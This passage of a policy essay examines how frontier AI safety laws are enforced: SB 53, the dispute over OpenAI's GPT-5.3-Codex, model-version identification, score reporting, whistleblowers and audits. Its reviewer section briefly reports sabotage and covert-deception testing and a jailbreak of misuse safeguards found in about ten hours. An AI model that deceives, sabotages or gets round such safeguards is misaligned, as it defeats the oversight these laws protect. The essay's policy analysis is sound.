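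If OpenAI is right about the rule, the dispute is about evidence instead. OpenAI said it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. It named one substitute, the TerminalBench benchmark, but the card doesn't give the model's score or the score that would have caused concern.

Other results in the card are mixed. US government testers saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." But the model solved none of the multistage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, a security company. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

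An outsider therefore cannot establish the first link, the rule, and more test results would not help. A court could decide what the framework requires, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

It is unclear which document California could have enforced. The Midas Project had based its complaint on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, almost four months after the release, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and identified it as the framework that SB 53 requires. A similar complaint would be harder to make under the newer document, which describes its middle cybersecurity tier in much the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*'s High level but does not attach misalignment safeguards to it. OpenAI instead commits to safeguards tailored to a model's capability and deployment.

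Before SB 53 took effect, outsiders had caught an apparent breach at another company, xAI. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, soon after publishing its safety policy in August 2025. According to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, company documents showed the release violated the policy. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, had pointed this out.

This method works only if a company makes specific promises and discloses what it did. If OpenAI had written less about the limits of its monitoring, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. A company that expects such complaints may decide to publish less, unless someone else can check what it leaves out.

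### What a missing report proves

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, shows how hard it can be to enforce a disclosure rule when companies publish nothing. The law binds employers and employment agencies, not the developers of the software they use. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

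A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell from that alone whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer might not use an automated hiring tool, or might use one that the law does not cover. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if its output is the only factor, is the most important factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

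Suppose a bank evaluates job applicants using a software score weighted at 40%, an interview at 35% and a written test at 25%. The law applies because the score is the most important factor. If the bank lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises the interview's to 40%, the law probably does not apply, although the software still influences every decision. Nobody outside the bank can see the weights. Many companies publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which of them were required to, a result that researchers who studied the law call "null compliance."

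The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. If all 17 were real violations, the city caught about 6% of them.

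The city had also received only two complaints in two years, which is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

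The transparency report requirement in frontier AI laws should be easier to enforce. Few companies train models above the threshold, and they announce their releases, so outsiders would notice a missing report. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are closer to the New York case, because outsiders cannot tell when one is missing.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

Even if a developer publishes its test results, an outsider who wants to check them may not be able to find the same model. Anyone with a copy of a conventional program can identify it exactly by calculating a short code, called a hash, from its file. If the file changes, so does the hash. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the file, and so cannot calculate its hash.

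*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a model's public name refers to a whole configuration, including the model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, settings, software and hardware. The company can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so a researcher who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether the results still applied.

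The paper defines when a name is reliable. Let *i* be the name, *c* the context in which someone uses it (such as a date, a country or a type of account) and *r*(*i*; *c*) the configuration that answers. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A safety claim is "bound" if the name is stable in every context where people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but nobody can later tell which system that was.

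Suppose an auditor finds in March that Alder 2 refuses 196 of 200 dangerous requests. In June, a journalist sends it the same requests and it refuses 180. The auditor may have made a mistake, the developer may have changed the model, or the journalist's account may have had a different filter. If the name "Alder 2" can refer to different systems at different times or on different accounts, the journalist cannot tell which explanation is correct.

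One of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards sends some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. This is a sensible precaution, but an outsider who tested the product's hacking ability through an ordinary account might partly have been testing the weaker model.

OpenAI gives developers a code, the "system fingerprint," that is supposed to help them notice changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it for six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, was stable enough to identify a configuration. Outsiders therefore cannot use the code to identify what they tested. This does not prove that the models' behavior kept changing, because a new code may reflect only a harmless server update.

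The paper proposes two solutions. In the first, the company's own computers produce a cryptographic proof of which configuration is running, so the company has to cooperate. The second is behavioral fingerprinting, in which outsiders send a model test prompts and check whether its answers still match an earlier pattern. They can do this without the company's help, but a company that knew or guessed the prompts could adjust a new configuration to give the old answers. An auditor with access to the company's systems could use both methods.

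### What a score needs beside it

A reporting standard for evaluations would specify what developers must publish with each score, so that others could interpret it and try to repeat the test. The GPT-5.3-Codex card already includes much of this information, without which its scores could be misleading.

In one exercise, the model had to break into simulated computer networks, and it passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%). OpenAI gave it 16 attempts at each scenario and counted a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Sixteen attempts may be the right number for judging what a determined attacker could do, but a reader who did not know the number could easily think the model was far more reliable than it was.

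Missing results can also change a score. The card gives an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, a pass rate of 47% in the same exercise, but four of its 15 results are blank. The figure is correct only if the blanks count as failures. The model passed seven of the 11 scenarios that have a result, or 64%. In another test, technical difficulties kept OpenAI from running six of the 40 challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the other 34. Its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%.

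Refusals can also distort a comparison between models. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said this was why the older model appeared to do worse. Without the refusal rates, a reader might have concluded that the newer model was much better at biology.

A standard could require developers to publish all of these details, plus the cut-off and the exact version tested, for every test they rely on to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers could still keep the test questions secret. Such a standard would not have settled what OpenAI's framework meant, but it would have required OpenAI to publish the scores and cut-offs behind its conclusion about autonomy.

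### False statements and fines

SB 53 bans a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, as well as about catastrophic risk. The ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a court decided that the Preparedness Framework was binding in February and that the Midas Project had read it correctly. OpenAI's claim that it had complied would then be false, but the company might avoid a penalty for the claim by showing that it had reasonably believed its own interpretation. It could still be penalized for failing to follow the framework, which is a separate violation with no good-faith exception.

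Lawmakers added the exception shortly before they passed the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest companies it can apply to, which take in $500 million, and 0.005% for a company that takes in $20 billion.

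The total penalty could be higher if a court found several violations. Nolan reports that penalties in the Codex case could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The statute ties the amount to severity but does not specify whether each day, or each model, counts as a separate violation.

Business groups argued that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. A grace period would be reasonable for a broken contact link, but for a missing safeguard it would let a company release a dangerous model and fix the problem two months later. Because the penalty depends on severity, a court can already impose smaller penalties for minor errors.

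The size of the fine may matter less than how likely the state is to impose one. The legislative analysis estimated that any enforcement staff the state's Department of Justice hired might cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That would pay for only a few lawyers to enforce the law against some of the richest companies in the world. The European Commission can make a stronger threat, because it can have a model withdrawn from the market as well as fine its developer.

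### What whistleblowers can add

Employees can see evidence that a watchdog cannot, such as the autonomy results that OpenAI did not publish. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, but the list does not include journalists or groups like the Midas Project.

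Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

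These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The final amendments removed contractors, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's general whistleblower law does not cover them either. AI companies often use contractors for safety work such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A contractor who discovers that a company has ignored her results may therefore have much less protection than an employee doing the same work.

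Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" goes too far for employees, because the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. An OpenAI accountant who reported that the company had skipped a required safeguard would therefore have the general law's protection, though not SB 53's special protections. The general law would not protect her if she reported a serious danger that broke no law.

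Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must each year publish anonymized information about reports made under SB 53. A whistleblower's evidence may lead to an investigation, but the public may never learn which company it concerned.

### What outside reviewers have examined

Four outside organizations tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI summarized their results in the card.

| Reviewer | What it tested | Main result |
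|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking skills | Succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, but solved none of the multistage scenarios |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Scored 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage ability, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex; rarely deceived covertly |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Hacking skills | Found previously unknown bugs in real software |
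| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards against misuse | Testers found a way around them in about ten hours |

The British result shows what outsiders can add. OpenAI's own red-teamers had spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many different requests, and found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. OpenAI cited this high level of effort as a reason for confidence. The British testers needed about ten hours to develop one that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. Repeated attempts might alert OpenAI's account monitoring, so a real attacker could have a harder time. Still, the time one group needed is a poor guide to how long a more skilled group would take.

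None of these tests answered the question in the Midas Project's complaint. Apollo came closest, but its sabotage tests used short tasks and told the model to carry out the sabotage, so they could not show whether the model would act on its own over a long period. The card also did not describe any of the four as checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further, because they examine the company's reasoning as well as its model. For a review of its sabotage report, Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR could then judge whether the evidence supported the rating. But a company can break a promise and still have a sound argument that its risk is low, or keep every promise in a framework that does not make its models safe.

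### How an independent audit would work

An independent audit would directly check whether the developer had kept its promises. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. California's bill originally required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in the final amendments. OpenAI, at least, seems willing to accept a version of the Illinois law. In June 2026, while the Illinois bill was still pending, it published a federal blueprint that would codify the bill along with the California and New York laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

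To resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would need internal records of how many employees used the model, the results of the autonomy tests, and when OpenAI first interpreted the rule as it does now. Some of these records should exist, because OpenAI commits in its framework to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. OpenAI's claim of good faith would be much stronger if the group had adopted the narrower interpretation before the model's results came in, but the interpretation would look more like an excuse if it first appeared after the model had triggered the requirement.

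The auditor would also need a clear standard. An auditor can check a promise to run a test before release, but not a promise to take "appropriate" measures unless someone defines the word. The auditor must also apply the version of the framework that was in force at the time. If the wording allows two interpretations, the auditor could report the result under each one and ask the regulator to choose. If the regulator did so regularly, its public rulings would accumulate, and companies would find it harder to claim on the day of a release that the wording is ambiguous.

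Auditors will find it difficult to be independent because the developer will probably choose and pay them, as companies do with financial auditors. An evaluator may also depend on the developer for early access to its next model. Regulators could limit how much other work an auditor does for the same company, require a change of auditor every few years, or choose the auditor themselves and charge the company.

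Finally, the auditor has to publish an opinion that outsiders can use. Readers would learn very little from "The company has robust processes." A more useful opinion, here about an invented model, might read, "The developer complied with version 3 of its framework in 2028, except that its staff used Alder 4 for 19 days before the required monitoring was in place." Readers could trace that statement to a rule, a model and an action without seeing the confidential evidence.

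Even a good annual audit may come too late to affect a release. OpenAI launched Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex. A year-end audit would have examined the February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex only after a far more capable model was in use. Audits are better suited to finding weak procedures before the next release than to stopping a dangerous model.

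### Secrecy, cost and the supply of auditors

Developers' main objection is likely to be that an audit could expose their secrets. In 2025, business groups objected even to the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state. An auditor would see much more. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and secure channels like those auditors already use in other fields. The auditor could also read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises and take no copies. Some risk would remain, but a developer already trusts many of its own employees with the same files.

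Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, and larger competitors would spend a much smaller share. Senior engineers' time might be a greater burden than the auditor's fee. An audit could also have some benefit before it begins, because research on workplaces has found that employees tend to do better work when they expect one.

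The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Few people understand frontier models well enough to question a developer's judgment, and companies and governments compete to hire them. Of the people who worked with Ziosi on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third Cal OES. Such moves spread expertise but make it harder to find auditors with no ties to the companies they examine.

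The state will need its own experts to review the auditors' work. New York City already required bias audits, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the city did not review them adequately.

Illinois could reduce the shortage of specialists by dividing the work. Ordinary auditors could check whether a developer ran each promised test before release, which version it tested, and when each safeguard took effect. These checks require careful work with records more than deep knowledge of AI. The specialists could then concentrate on questions such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy.
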